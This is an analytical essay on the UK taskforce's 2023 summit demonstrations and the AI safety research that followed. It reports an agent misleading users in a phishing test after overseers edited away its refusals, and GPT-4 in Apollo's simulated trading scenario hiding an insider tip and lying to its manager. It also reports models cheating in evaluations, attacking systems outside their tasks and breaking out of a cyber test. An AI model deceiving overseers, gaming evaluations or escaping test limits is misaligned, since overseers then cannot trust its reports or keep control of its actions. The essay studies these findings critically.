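The agents succeeded in 9 of 48 runs. The best agent, which used GPT-4 and could pass parts of a task to fresh copies of the model, succeeded four times. The eight harder tasks included creating a Bitcoin wallet, counting the dogs in a picture and setting up a small language model on a rented server.

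The agents often produced a sensible plan and completed many of its steps, then failed to recover when something went wrong. Some kept repeating the same failing command. One made up an answer when it had to find a company's new employees. The Claude agent had to make sure that the program controlling it would always restart after a failure. While testing its solution, it issued a command that would have shut down the real program if it had been on the same machine.

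Kinniment and colleagues concluded that the four agents were far from being able to replicate and adapt on their own, since they had failed at considerably easier tasks. This conclusion is convincing for those agents, but the researchers did not treat it as a limit on what the underlying models could do, because someone might write a better scaffold or fine-tune a model for such work. The released version of GPT-4 had already completed a few more tasks than an earlier version, possibly because OpenAI had fine-tuned it for other purposes between the two versions. The researchers also did not think the tests gave good assurance about the next generation of models.

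### The phishing example

For the summit, the taskforce and ARC Evals chose one of the two hardest tasks, a targeted phishing attack. The agent had to trick a particular university student into giving up login details. The student had volunteered, and the overseers intercepted any messages.

According to the AI Safety Institute, the agent planned the attack, researched the student accurately in one instance and drafted a message. It then failed to finish setting up an email account, and its fake university website was unconvincing. None of the four agents in the published tests completed the task either.

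The agent did somewhat worse in the published run that Kinniment and colleagues describe in detail, because it researched a different person with the same name. The accurate research probably came from another run, since the summit presentation included unpublished work by ARC Evals.

The two accounts also give different impressions of how independently the agent acted. The AI Safety Institute wrote that the instruction to steal the login details was "the only input provided to the model" and that the overseer had to intervene very little. In the published run, the model refused to continue ten times, about 6% of its actions, and each time the overseers changed its text so that it continued. Kinniment and colleagues explained that they were testing the agents' ability to do the tasks and not their inclination, and the changes were reasonable for that purpose. But an audience told only about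 the single instruction could easily have thought the model more willing than it was.

The example also doesn't fit well in a session on loss of control, because the agent was following its users' instructions. It is better evidence about misuse and about how much supervision a criminal's agent would have needed in 2023. Apollo's experiment was more relevant to loss of control, because its agent did something it had been told was wrong.

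### Apollo's simulated stock trader

Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research had GPT-4 play Alpha, an automated trader managing a portfolio for a fictional company called WhiteStone. The experiment took place entirely in text. GPT-4 could look up market data, trade shares and message colleagues, and the researchers supplied simulated results. It had a private notepad for its reasoning and had to report its trades to its manager, Amy.

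The researchers then put the model under pressure in three ways, according to Live Science's *ChatGPT will lie, cheat and use insider trading when under pressure*. The manager wrote that the company was doing badly and needed a much better quarter. The model tried and failed to find promising trades with low or medium risk. A colleague sent an email predicting a downturn.

Another colleague, Sally, then gave the model a tip that two companies were about to announce a merger, which would drive up the price of a stock. The researchers had told the model in its prompt that insider trading was illegal and that management disapproved of it. It could buy the stock, look for another investment or write to someone at the firm. If it bought the stock, it had to explain the trade to Amy. If its explanation left out the tip, the researchers asked whether it had known about the merger beforehand.

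The model's private notepad is evidence that it left the tip out of its report deliberately, rather than just to keep the report short. In an example from the summit, quoted in the BBC's *AI bot capable of insider trading and lying, say researchers*, the model reasoned that "the risk associated with not acting seems to outweigh the insider trading risk". In another run, it wrote "I must mention only the public market data in my message" before reporting to Amy.

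The researchers wrote the earlier part of the transcript themselves, including simulated actions and reasons for taking them, and sampled 300 continuations from there instead of letting the model play through the whole story each time. *GPT-4 Wouldn’t Lie to Me . . . Would It?*, a summary of Apollo's paper by the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the resulting rates. The last column of this table is their product.

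| Step | Rate at this step | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|
| The model bought the stock | About 75% of runs | 75% |
| It did not disclose the tip in its report | About 78% of those trades | 59% |
| It denied having known about the merger | About 88% of those reports | 51% |

In about half of all runs, the model traded on the tip, hid it and lied when asked directly. The 88% lying rate applies only to runs in which the model had already traded and concealed the reason.

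The government's figure for the first step was 70%, not 75%, and the AI Safety Institute did not explain the difference. The demonstration took place on 1 November and Apollo published its paper on 9 November, so the government may have used results from an earlier set of runs. Chance could then explain the gap, since two sets of 300 runs with the same underlying rate would differ by five percentage points or more nearly one time in five. The government may also have rounded the figure down, but neither explanation would change what the experiment shows.

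### How the results changed with the prompt

Apollo also changed the pressure on the model and its instructions. DeepLearning.AI reports these results:

| Version | Runs in which the model traded | Trades in which it hid the tip |
|---|---|---|
| Original scenario | About 75% | About 78% |
| Instructions discouraging illegal trades | About 8% | About 95% |
| No email about the firm's poor performance | 10% | 61% |
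| No pressure from emails or failed trades | 0% | Not applicable |

Encouraging illegal trades had the opposite effect and made them more common. Apollo also varied the risk of getting caught.

With stricter instructions, the share of all runs with a hidden trade fell from about 59% to about 8%, because the model made far fewer illegal trades. The figure of 95% covers only the runs in which the model traded despite the instructions, about 24 if Apollo again used 300 runs. It therefore doesn't show by itself that stricter instructions made the model less honest. Instructions that stress how wrong a trade is may also give the model more reason to hide one.

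Published summaries disagree about whether any version of the scenario stopped the insider trading completely. Live Science reports that none brought the rate of insider trading or deception to zero, even with strong discouragement. DeepLearning.AI describes a version with no emails about poor performance and no failed trades, in which the model never traded illegally. Live Science was perhaps referring only to the changes in instructions. In either case, pressure had a very large effect, since removing a single email cut the trading rate by 65 percentage points.

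### What one constructed scenario can show

Apollo's experiment is good evidence that GPT-4 can deceive its users without being told to, even though OpenAI had trained it to be helpful, harmless and honest. One clear example is enough to show this, so for this purpose it hardly matters how often the model lied.

Like any demonstration, the experiment cannot show how common the behaviour would be in real use. With 300 runs, the trading rate in the original scenario has a margin of error of about five percentage points either way, and more runs would only make the estimate for that scenario more precise. A real trading firm would give its agent different instructions, colleagues and history, and Apollo's own variations show how much such changes matter.

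A real-world rate would also depend on how often an agent met such a temptation. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent received an illegal tip once in every 1,000 decisions, and that one in ten of these tips came when the firm was under severe pressure. If the agent then behaved as GPT-4 did, the tips received under pressure would lead to an illegal trade about once in 13,000 decisions. A small firm might overlook something that rare, but it could still be serious for a bank that ran thousands of such agents. In 2023 nobody had the real figures needed for this calculation.

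Apollo's Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn wrote that, with only one example, they would treat the result as an "existence proof" and not draw conclusions about how likely the behaviour was in practice. The AI Safety Institute repeated this caveat. Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, told the BBC that his team had to look for such a scenario and that he found it a little reassuring that it was "hard-ish to find". He described the behaviour as "more of an accident" than a plot and thought that models would not act this way in most situations.

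Hobbhahn's remark about the search is another reason not to treat the 75% figure as typical. If researchers try several scenarios and develop the one in which the model misbehaves, a high rate is partly a result of that choice, though the demonstration still shows that the model can misbehave.

In *Our research on strategic deception presented at the UK's AI Safety Summit* (2023), Apollo Research argued that more capable and autonomous AIs that deceived their overseers could lead to loss of human control. The experiment alone is not enough to support this wider warning. GPT-4's lies were easy to catch because the researchers could read its reasoning and already knew about the tip. Hobbhahn said that current models could not deceive anyone in a meaningful way, but he worried that the step from them to models that could was not very big. No test of GPT-4 could confirm that forecast about later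 models.

### Objections to the method

Researchers at AISI later sharply criticised this type of research. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compared studies of "scheming" AI with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. The ape researchers had relied too much on striking anecdotes and had unconsciously prompted the animals to make the right signs. Summerfield and colleagues saw similar problems in the AI studies, and their examples included Apollo's trading experiment. They wanted better methods because they took the risk of scheming seriously.

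Their objection about artificial scenarios applies fairly strongly to Apollo's work. Researchers often write an elaborate story in which an unethical act is a convenient way to reach a goal, and then report that the model chose it. The model might not do the same in a less contrived situation. Apollo had also written the model's earlier actions and reasons. Some of that text weighed the risks and profits of trades, so the model was continuing a transcript that already had that focus.

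Summerfield and colleagues also criticised many studies for lacking proper control conditions. This criticism is less fair to Apollo's study, because the versions with less pressure served as controls and gave very different results.

A third objection is that a model with two conflicting goals may just waver between them. Summerfield and colleagues pointed out that a model might waver in the same way between recommending two desserts, and nobody would find that sinister. Conflicting goals may well explain GPT-4's trade, since the firm needed profits and disapproved of insider trading. They explain the lie less well, because reporting honestly to Amy was part of the job and the trade had already happened by the time she asked about the merger.

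Summerfield and colleagues also doubted that such behaviour reveals anything about a model's own goals. They compared a model to an actor who can play a gangster convincingly without being one. This is a good argument against claims about what GPT-4 "wanted", but it is less reassuring for a company that uses an agent, because the company also gives the model a role through a prompt, and the model can spend the company's money while playing that role.

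In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) rebuilt parts of the trading scenario with two newer models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6. He measured how strongly each model favoured "yes" or "no" before it answered, which separates a preference for lying from a random choice of words. Randomness can hardly explain most of Apollo's result, since an answer that appears 88% of the time is usually the one the model favours.

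Shkolnikov's most useful test varied only what the manager, Amy, knew. In one version she had already seen the tip, so a lie could not mislead her. In the other she knew only what was in the report. Gemma's preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher in the second version and Qwen's was 13 points higher, so the models were not just producing false statements regardless of their effect. But the result depended heavily on how he worded the question. The differences were 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen with one wording, and only 8 and 1 with the other.

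He also found that telling the models to hide the source increased concealment much more than giving them a reason to hide it. The increase was about 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. Shkolnikov concluded that Apollo's experiment did not establish that GPT-4 had formed a deceptive aim of its own, because the role and the objective came from the prompt. His paper is a single-author preprint covering two fairly small models, and GPT-4 may have worked differently. Still, his conclusion seems right, and it does not contradict Apollo's narrower claim.

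### Agents and deception in 2025 and 2026

The 2023 evidence is most out of date on how little agents could do. In late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 5% of the software tasks in AISI's tests that would take a person at least an hour. By mid-2025 they completed more than 40%. AISI also reported that success rates in its self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. These tests cover separate skills that an agent would need to replicate, such as obtaining computing power, and AISI cautions that the improvement has come only in controlled, simplified environments. As of December 2025 it had no evidence of models trying to replicate unprompted.

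Other researchers now reuse Apollo's scenario as a standard test. Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (*When Agents Collude*, 2026) ran it on seven models with public weights, under four kinds of instructions and five kinds of pressure. They also compared single agents with teams of three, in which one agent gathered information, another recommended a strategy and the third made the trade and reported it.

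| Share of all runs | Single agents | Teams of three |
|---|---|---|
| Traded on the tip | 35.4% | 68.2% |
| Traded, hid the tip and kept up the deception when questioned | 31.0% | 62.2% |

The single agents traded less often than GPT-4 had in 2023, but the rates are not directly comparable because the averages include runs in which the agents were told to be ethical or ruthless. Single agents that traded kept up the deception in about 88% of cases, compared with about 69% for GPT-4 in Apollo's original test. The behaviour is therefore not unique to GPT-4. But Onyame and colleagues used the same basic story in all their thousands of runs, so the results do not show how often agents would behave this way at a real firm. The seven models were also not among the most advanced of 2026.

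Onyame and colleagues fine-tuned the models on examples of honesty unrelated to insider trading, which reduced the share of team runs with sustained deception from 62% to 30%. Using a small model trained for honesty to guide a larger one cut that share from 80% to 3% under the most severe pressure when the instructions also stressed ethics.

More natural evidence has come from tests in which nobody set out to tempt the model, such as the cyber evaluations in which AISI found cheating in 2026. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked sometimes tried to cheat, although no prompt had suggested it. Some searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked systems outside the task. In one case AISI had accidentally set an impossible task, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own testing system. The attempt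 set off a security alert but did no damage.

The complaint about contrived stories applies less to this evidence, but the evidence is also less clearly about deception. AISI uses "cheating" without implying an intention to deceive, and some models said that what they had done was allowed, perhaps because they had misunderstood the rules. More capable models did not cheat more often. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Shkolnikov regards this incident as strong evidence of capability and of a control problem, but not of malicious or deceptive aims, because the goal came from the test.

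People need to be able to detect such behaviour, whatever its cause. In a toy experiment by Redwood Research that the AI Safety Institute (AISI) described after the summit, a weaker model missed about half of the faults that a stronger model had deliberately planted in its code. In AISI's newer results, models did not consistently admit to cheating when asked, and described it as wrong less than half of the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention it. A private notepad like the one that made GPT-4's lies easy to see in 2023 may therefore be a poor guide to what later models do. AISI now uses both an automated monitor and people who read the transcripts, but the extra checking takes time. Cheating also significantly affected an evaluation of the model GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, formerly ARC Evals.

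## Tests of biased advice and of the pace of progress

Government researchers seem to have done a larger share of the work on societal harm and the pace of progress than of the work on loss of control. In its February 2024 account, the AI Safety Institute described two tests of bias without naming an outside partner, and credited a test on microbiology to its "in-house research team". All three tests probably needed only ordinary public access to the models.

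### Stereotypes in generated images

One of the bias tests repeated published research. In *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) studied Stable Diffusion, a freely available model that generates images from text. They asked it for face photos of people such as "an attractive person" or "a software developer", and generated 100 images for each description. For ten occupations, they used software to sort the faces by apparent sex and race, then compared the results with American employment statistics. The software classed 99% of the pictured software developers as white, whereas 56% of real software developers in the United States described themselves as white. It classed every pictured flight attendant as female, although women were only a slight majority of real flight attendants.

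More careful prompts often failed to remove the stereotypes. When Bianchi and colleagues asked for "a white poor person", most of the faces still had darker skin, some with added features such as blue eyes. OpenAI's image model DALL-E had guardrails against bias and produced a wider range of faces for occupations. But when the researchers asked it for a disabled woman leading a meeting, it showed her listening to someone else.

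The government researchers gave the same prompts to a newer and wider range of open and closed models and took the first 12 images from each. Image quality had improved, but the AI Safety Institute reported that the bias persisted. In some cases the prompt "a poor white person" still produced mostly non-white faces.

Taking the first 12 images stopped the researchers from picking the worst ones, but 12 is too few to measure a rate well. If six of 12 images showed a stereotype, the true rate could plausibly be from 21% to 79%. With 50 out of 100, the range would be 40% to 60%. AISI did not publish the counts or the names of the models, so the bias might have fallen a lot since the original study or not at all.

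It was still a sensible project for a new team, because the team could check its methods against a known result. The images also suited the summit, since a minister could see the problem without knowing how the model worked. Bianchi and colleagues had emphasised striking images for a similar reason, citing research that vivid examples of harm make people more aware of a risk and more willing to act.

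### Career advice for invented teenagers

The other bias test was new and examined what AISI called allocative bias, which affects who gets money or opportunities. The researchers invented profiles of teenagers with different academic interests, hobbies and personalities. They varied the teenager's sex or the parents' occupations, a proxy for social class, to see whether an LLM would recommend a different career.

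They had the LLM act as the teenager's friend, as some existing apps do, and recommend a main career path based on what it had learned during the friendship. Researchers had looked only for prejudiced answers in many earlier tests of bias. The government team wanted a setting in which bias could cost the user a measurable amount of future earnings.

The AI Safety Institute published figures for one profile, a teenager interested in French and history. The last column here shows the remainder after subtracting the other two.

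| What the LLM was told about the parents | Diplomat | Historian | Other careers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affluent | 93% | 4% | 3% |
| Less affluent | 13% | 74% | 13% |

When the parents were affluent, the LLM favoured diplomat over historian by about 23 to 1. When they were less affluent, it favoured historian by nearly 6 to 1. Both ratios are far from even, so the reversal was more than a small shift between two closely matched options.

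Chance is also an implausible explanation. AISI did not publish the number of runs, but if the percentages are shares of the LLM's answers, it would take at least 27 answers to produce both 93% and 4%. With that many answers, a gap of 80 percentage points would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

The LLM probably picked up an association between diplomacy and privilege from its training text. A good adviser might consider a family's means and warn a poorer teenager about a career that starts with unpaid work. That is a weak defence of the LLM here, because diplomats draw a salary from the start, while academic historians usually need years of postgraduate study.

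The example is good evidence that one model gave one invented teenager very different advice because of the parents' wealth. As with Apollo's stock trader, one case cannot show how common the behaviour is. AISI did not name the model or give an average across the profiles. It also said the advice could be biased by sex, but gave no figures.

A fuller report would have included the average change in expected earnings, which was the reason for choosing careers as the subject. It would also have compared the effect of the parents' wealth with that of an irrelevant detail, such as the family's street name, since LLMs can react to small changes in wording. No real teenagers took part, so the test could not show whether anyone would follow the advice. AISI seems to have recognised this weakness, because it planned to base later evaluations on more realistic user behaviour.

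Even so, the career test is probably the best evidence of what the government's researchers could do on their own to study societal harms. They turned an original idea into a test that anyone with access to a chatbot could repeat.

### The work of the Collective Intelligence Project

Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang of the Collective Intelligence Project may have helped develop the bias tests, since the Frontier AI Taskforce wanted them to spend their secondment helping to develop "a range of social evaluations for frontier models". AISI did not say which tests, if any, they worked on.

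Their best-known research from that autumn was a different project with Anthropic. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly by having them follow a list of principles, which it calls a constitution. Its staff had written the existing one. The Collective Intelligence Project announced in *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* that the two had trained a model on a constitution written with the help of about 1,000 Americans.

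For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 adults, chosen to match the American population by age, sex, income and region, but left out people who had never heard of generative AI. The participants proposed 1,127 rules for a chatbot and cast 38,252 votes on each other's proposals. Removing duplicates and unusable entries left 275 statements.

Software divided the participants into two groups according to how they had voted. Instead of just keeping the most popular statements, the researchers scored each one by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other. A statement with 90% support in one group and 50% in the other scored 0.45. The cut-off was 0.723, which requires about 85% support in both groups, or 72% in one if everyone in the other agrees.

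The legal paper *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. This is only partly fair, because a bare majority was far from enough, though a minority too small or scattered to form its own group could still be outvoted.

Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics. On a standard test of social bias, the public's model was less biased in all nine categories, with an especially large difference on disability. The researchers had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its constitution, so they could not be sure why the scores differed.

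This was good research, but it added little to what the government could do in October 2023. Everyone who wrote it came from the Collective Intelligence Project or Anthropic. The Frontier AI Taskforce nevertheless linked to the project in its second progress report as a recent publication by its "research team and partners". The link also shows the problem of independence, because two people chosen to help the government test frontier models were working with a company that made such models. Anthropic published its own account on 17 October, less than six weeks after Hogarth had announced the pair's secondment.

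The taskforce announced in October that Rumman Chowdhury would develop its evaluations of societal impacts and its safety infrastructure, but she had left by February, and AISI did not credit any published test to her. She can't have contributed much to either bias test unless she had started well before the announcement.

Bias later became less prominent in the institute's work. In November 2023 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the likely subjects of its early evaluations. By February, AISI was focusing more on psychological effects and how LLMs influence people's beliefs. A job advertisement from June 2026, *Research Engineer*, lists crime, trust in information, psychological wellbeing and manipulation by criminals as subjects for the societal impacts team, but does not mention bias.

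### The microbiology questions

To measure the pace of progress, the in-house team gave 101 microbiology questions to a set of LLMs from 2021 to 2023. According to the AI Safety Institute, accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% in two years.

The sample is small, but the rise is far too large to be due to chance in which questions the team chose. If the 101 questions are treated as a random sample of similar ones, the 95% confidence interval is about 50% to 70% for the score of 60%, and about 2% to 11% for the score of 5%. The interval for the 55-point rise is roughly 45 to 65 points.

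The starting score of 5% is strange, though. If each question had offered four possible answers, random guessing would have got about 25% right, and the chance of getting five or fewer right out of 101 would have been about one in 10 million. AISI did not describe the format, but the score suggests that the models either had to write their own answers or often failed to give a valid one.

Many language models in 2021 were poor at following instructions and might continue a question with more questions. If the team marked such replies as wrong, some of the rise from 5% to 60% came from models learning to answer when asked, rather than learning microbiology. The 5% score would then understate how much microbiology the 2021 models had learned, though the 60% score would not be affected.

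The team also gave no human score for comparison. A model that scores 60% is a weak assistant if microbiologists get 95% on these questions, but it is already ahead of them if they get only 50% because the questions come from many specialities. AISI did not say whether the questions or their answers were available online, where newer models could have memorised them in training. A written test is also poor evidence of whether someone could use a model's knowledge at a laboratory bench. Later research on biological misuse found that performance there was much harder to improve.

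AISI used the result to support its view that future models would probably be much more capable. That was reasonable, but two scores are a poor basis for a forecast. Accuracy could not rise by another 55 points, because that would take it to 115%, so gains on this test had to slow even if the models kept improving just as fast. The team would soon have needed harder questions, because a nearly solved test can no longer detect improvement.

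The team gained a test it could quickly rerun on each new model without hiring a contractor. The test covered only written knowledge in one science, but a permanent institute needs this kind of routine measurement. By the end of 2025, AISI had evaluated more than 30 models in biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and other fields.

### Unpredictable progress

The taskforce gave one of its demonstrations at Bletchley on "unpredictable progress", but almost nothing is known about it. The AI Safety Institute (AISI) mentioned the session in a single sentence and gave no example of what the audience saw, though it gave examples for the other three subjects. The microbiology scores would have fitted the subject well, but AISI presented them as part of its research on misuse.

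Delegates also discussed the subject at a separate round table, chaired by Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The UK government's programme, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), listed two topics for it: sudden "leaps" in ability as companies built larger models, and new methods for forecasting these leaps. The discussion was closed, but the chairs reported back in a livestream, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit Day one*.

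Zeng's published summary, in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), records that AI systems were already far more capable than many people had predicted a few years earlier. It says more surprises were very likely, partly because developers could connect models to too many other systems for anyone to work through all the combinations before release. It also warns that a developer cannot withdraw an openly released model if it turns out to be dangerous. The summary contains no forecast and does not describe any forecasting method.

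Hogarth had made a more definite forecast two days earlier, in the Frontier AI Taskforce's second progress report. The Taskforce expected that in the first half of 2024 "a small handful of companies" would finish training models that could bring "another significant jump in capabilities" beyond the best models of 2023.

He was right that several companies would have stronger models. Google previewed Gemini 1.5 Pro in February 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 in March and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June, and OpenAI released GPT-4o in May. Release dates are only a rough check on his prediction, because some of these models had probably finished most of their training in 2023, and others that finished training by June may have come out later.

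It is harder to judge whether the new models amounted to a significant jump, because Hogarth did not define one and wrote only that the models "could" produce it. The new models were better than GPT-4 at many tasks, and some could handle much longer documents or respond to speech. But the improvement was probably smaller than the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which many readers in 2023 would have had in mind. The forecast was therefore about right on timing but somewhat too high on the size of the improvement.

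A clearer jump came in September 2024, when OpenAI released a preview of o1. It was much better at difficult problems in mathematics and science, mainly because OpenAI had trained it to reason at length before answering. Hogarth's forecast of a jump was only a few months early, but anyone preparing tests in the expectation that progress would come only from larger models would have been looking for the wrong kind of change.

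## The Bletchley session and what the institute still had to build

The taskforce presented its demonstrations in the opening session of the summit on 1 November. Its slot in the programme came after Donelan's opening remarks and comments by "nations at the frontier of AI development", and before the delegates split up for round tables. The taskforce had prepared ten-minute demonstrations on four subjects: misuse, societal harm, loss of human control and unpredictable progress.

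The AI Safety Institute later described a broad audience of policymakers, academics, civil society and industry figures. Some of the politicians came from countries that had played little part in earlier international talks on AI. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, by the American think tank CSIS, lists nine countries at the summit, including China, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, that were outside the main groups in which richer countries had discussed the subject. Ten minutes was enough to show these delegates an AI agent trading on an inside tip, but it left little time to explain how the researchers had found that scenario or how much the result changed when they reworded the instructions.

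According to Computer Weekly, Hogarth told the delegates that the computing power behind AI had grown by a factor of 10 million in ten years, or about fivefold a year, and that he worried about progress outrunning society's ability to protect itself. But he said nobody in the room knew for sure whether the next jumps in computing power would lead to new abilities or harms. He said the taskforce had tried to bring "empiricism and rigour" to the question.

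### The papers on risk

The delegates also had a written report on the risks, which the government published on 26 October, the day Sunak announced the institute. The UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* describes the report's three parts. The main part was the discussion paper on frontier AI. The second assessed risks up to 2025, drawing partly on intelligence, and the third contained scenarios for 2030 from the Government Office for Science.

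The discussion paper covered societal harms, misuse and loss of control, with a separate passage on abilities that appear unexpectedly as models grow. Eight outside experts commented on a draft, including Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, who both sat on the taskforce's advisory board, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI. The UK government said that the paper did not represent its policy or the reviewers' views. It also acknowledged that some experts thought the risks were overstated, and that the paper concentrated on the evidence for the risks.

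In this paper, officials were more open about the weakness of the evidence than they could be in a ten-minute talk. They wrote that it was unclear whether frontier AI helped would-be makers of biological or chemical weapons more than web search did, because no study had yet controlled for this. They called loss of control through AI agents a "hypothetical and hotly disputed risk". They described safety testing as "ad-hoc", without established standards or scientific grounding. They also wrote that there was "little government capacity" for external checks on the companies' models, although Sunak spoke the same day of the government's "world-leading capability" to evaluate AI models.

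The UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* attracted attention because of its sources. Sunak called its publication a "highly unusual step" in *UK Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's speech on AI*, and Hogarth later wrote that the government had released previously classified information. The assessment combines intelligence assessments with research, expert advice and public sources, but it does not mark which judgement rests on which, so readers cannot tell what had been classified. A well-informed outsider could have reached most of the judgements.

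The judgements were still fairly good. The authors expected generative AI to amplify existing threats more than it created new ones, and thought it "unlikely" to automate computer hacking fully by 2025. "Unlikely" on their scale means a 25% to 35% chance, so the forecast was only mildly reassuring. It was narrowly right, since the first models to complete AISI's simulated attack on a company network came in 2026. The authors also expected openly released models to improve by 2025 without overtaking the best commercial ones. They thought terrorists planning physical attacks would still struggle to get materials and equipment and to learn the practical skills.

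The assessment ranked digital crime first among the dangers for both likelihood and impact. This category included cyber-attacks, fraud, scams, impersonation and images of child sexual abuse. The taskforce had studied cyber-attacks, and ARC Evals' phishing agent attempted a kind of fraud. But none of the published demonstrations covered voice cloning or abuse images, and the only example about disinformation was a single invented social media user. The taskforce may have left these crimes to the police and other parts of government that already worked on them. Even so, a delegate who saw only the demonstrations would have had a different impression of the most pressing dangers from one who read the assessment.

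### How the round tables took up the themes

After the opening session, delegates discussed the same four subjects in closed meetings. The government had published the meeting topics on 16 October, two weeks before Hogarth announced the subjects of the demonstrations, so the match probably reflects joint planning by DSIT officials and is not evidence that the demonstrations set the agenda. The government's summaries of the day's eight round tables, each agreed with the round table's chair, do not mention the demonstrations.

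François-Philippe Champagne, Canada's innovation minister, chaired the discussion of misuse. His group concluded that GPT-4 and similar models "make it slightly easier" for unsophisticated attackers to carry out cyber-attacks or design biological or chemical weapons. Even with "slightly", this conclusion was firmer than the evidence allowed. Trail of Bits had found only that LLMs might help novices with a few hacking tasks. The government's own discussion paper had left the question of biological weapons open a week earlier, and RAND later found in an experiment no significant benefit for people planning a biological attack.

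The discussion of loss of control, led by Singapore's communications minister Josephine Teo, stayed closer to the evidence. The group agreed that current systems were "relatively easily controlled" because they needed human prompting and usually failed at long plans, as ARC Evals had also found. They thought that current models posed no existential risk, but that nobody could rule one out for future models. They suggested that it might be right to restrict some frontier development, or even to pause parts of it. The agents in the published demonstrations were too weak to be dangerous, so the case for a pause depended on how fast later models would improve.

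Marietje Schaake of Stanford University led the round table on AI's effects on society. Her group called the known risks an "existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". They wanted evaluations that ran continuously and followed an AI system through real work instead of testing it on a fixed set of data. The government's two bias tests did not meet that standard, because in both, researchers gave models prepared prompts outside any real use. The group also wanted governments to bring ordinary citizens, young people and civil society onto their advisory boards, but the taskforce's board had no member from civil society.

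The other four round tables were about what to do. Donelan's group decided that standard benchmarks would have to come from trusted outsiders such as the new British and American institutes. A group on national policy found that "further consideration is needed to understand what work such institutes will take on". Sunak had announced the British institute only six days earlier, and DSIT had not yet published its plan.

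As chair of the summit, Sunak had to bring these views together. The UK government recorded in the chair's statement that participants had found misuse, loss of control and leaps in capability "particularly pressing". It also recorded a substantive discussion of societal harm, including "suggestions" that such risks might be urgent too. The taskforce had given societal harm its own demonstration, as it had the other three subjects, but the summit treated it as less urgent.

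### Praise, press and criticism

Apollo's simulated stock trader got the most visible press coverage of any demonstration. The BBC's headline described an AI bot "capable of insider trading and lying", which was a fair description of what the experiment had shown. Live Science later overstated the finding with a headline saying that ChatGPT "will lie, cheat and use insider trading when under pressure", which turned the result of one constructed scenario into a prediction. The researchers had warned against this, but a vivid example made the mistake easy, and the taskforce had chosen its examples partly to make an impression.

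The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, published on 2 November, reported "two days of praise" for the taskforce. In the attached statements, company leaders welcomed the institute and looked forward to what it might do, but wrote very little about the taskforce's work. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that the institute was "poised" to make important contributions to measuring the risks, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that it was "poised" to play an important role in independent evaluation. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, used the same word in a statement that Hogarth quoted three months later. LeCun hoped the institute would bring hard data to a field "rife with wild speculations".

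LeCun's support is the most interesting, because he had long dismissed fears that AI would escape human control. He and Amodei disagreed about the risks but could both favour measuring them. The other statements are weaker evidence of the institute's quality, because most came from companies whose models it planned to test, and supporting it in a government press release did not commit them to anything. In the same release, Nick Clegg of Meta asked for "effective and workable benchmarks", which left Meta free to object later that a particular test was unworkable.

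Many trade unions and civil society organisations, however, called the summit a "missed opportunity", Computer Weekly reported, because it concentrated on speculative future risks over harms that AI was already causing. They also objected that workers had been left out while large technology companies dominated the event. Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* reported that some experts had criticised the focus on speculative risks before the summit began. Sunak had said in his speech that the risks were serious but nothing to lose sleep over.

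This criticism fits the summit as a whole better than the taskforce's session. The bias tests used publicly available models, and the research with Faculty exposed weaknesses in the safeguards of existing products. Even Apollo's scenario used GPT-4. But the taskforce also gave time to unpredictable progress and to loss of control, which nobody had yet experienced outside experiments, and it had no demonstration about jobs or surveillance. The critics' complaint about who attended is harder to answer. People whose employers use software to recruit or monitor them could have told ministers about harms that a small team of machine learning researchers would not think to test.

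Companies at the round tables described their safety policies, and Alexandra van Huffelen, the Dutch digital minister, compared this to schoolchildren marking their own homework. The taskforce had used the same comparison in September to argue for independent testing. The discussions convinced van Huffelen that governments needed to "regulate as fast as we can", and she did not want them to stop at voluntary commitments.

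### Whether the demonstrations led to the institute

In February 2024, Hogarth wrote that the demonstrations and the discussion paper were meant to show that the government could build the technical capability to evaluate AI systems. He said this led to two "important outcomes" from the summit: the companies agreed to testing before and after release, and Sunak and Donelan decided to turn the taskforce into a permanent institute.

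The claim about the institute cannot be right as an account of the session, because Sunak announced the institute on 26 October, six days before the audience saw any demonstration. Hogarth had reported the announcement on 30 October. Ministers may have seen early versions of the demonstrations, and they presumably knew what was in a discussion paper published the same day as the announcement. They may also have created the institute partly because Hogarth had already hired a research team that they could make permanent. That would be an achievement of four months of recruitment, not of the session.

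The demonstrations probably had little effect on the testing agreement. They could have influenced it, since governments and companies announced it the day after the session, but ten countries, the European Union and a group of rival companies are unlikely to have written a joint statement overnight. Sunak had announced the first promises of access in June, and officials had spent the autumn negotiating over them. The demonstrations may have given some ministers a better reason to sign, or made it a little more embarrassing for a company to hold back, but no published statement by a signatory names them as a reason.

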